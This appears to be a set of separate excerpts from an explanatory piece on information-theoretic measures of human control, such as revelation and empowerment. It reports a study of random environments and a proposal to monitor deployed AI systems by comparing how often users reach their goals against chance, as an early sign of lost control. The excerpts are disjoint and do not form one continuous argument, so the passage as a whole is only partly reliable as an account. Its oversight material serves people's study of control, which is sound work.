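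The second gap shows up in an interface with two goals that delivers the one a person intends nine times in ten. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone secretly swaps the two controls, the person never gets what they want, but revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the intention just as well. Like empowerment and |M|, revelation does not distinguish an obedient son from one who always does the opposite of what he is told.

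Even without useless switches or swapped controls, the measures often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The same state was best by both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and by both revelation and the minimum derived from individual power in only 41.8%.

They also suggest using the idea to monitor AI systems already in use. If records of past interactions included people's goals, one could compare how often people achieved those goals with how often they would have done so by chance. If the rates were 80% and 25%, for example, revelation would have to be at least 0.96 bits. A fall in this figure over time could be a sign that users were losing control.

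We could not tell who was responsible from revelation alone, because it would be 0 both under A's threat and if the door had rusted open. W, calculated over all four ways the guard's shift can end, separates these cases, since it stays at 1 bit under the threat and falls to 0 if the door is stuck. W alone does not detect the threat, but if the guard has two results open to him and brings about the same one whatever he would like to do with the door, he may well be acting under pressure.
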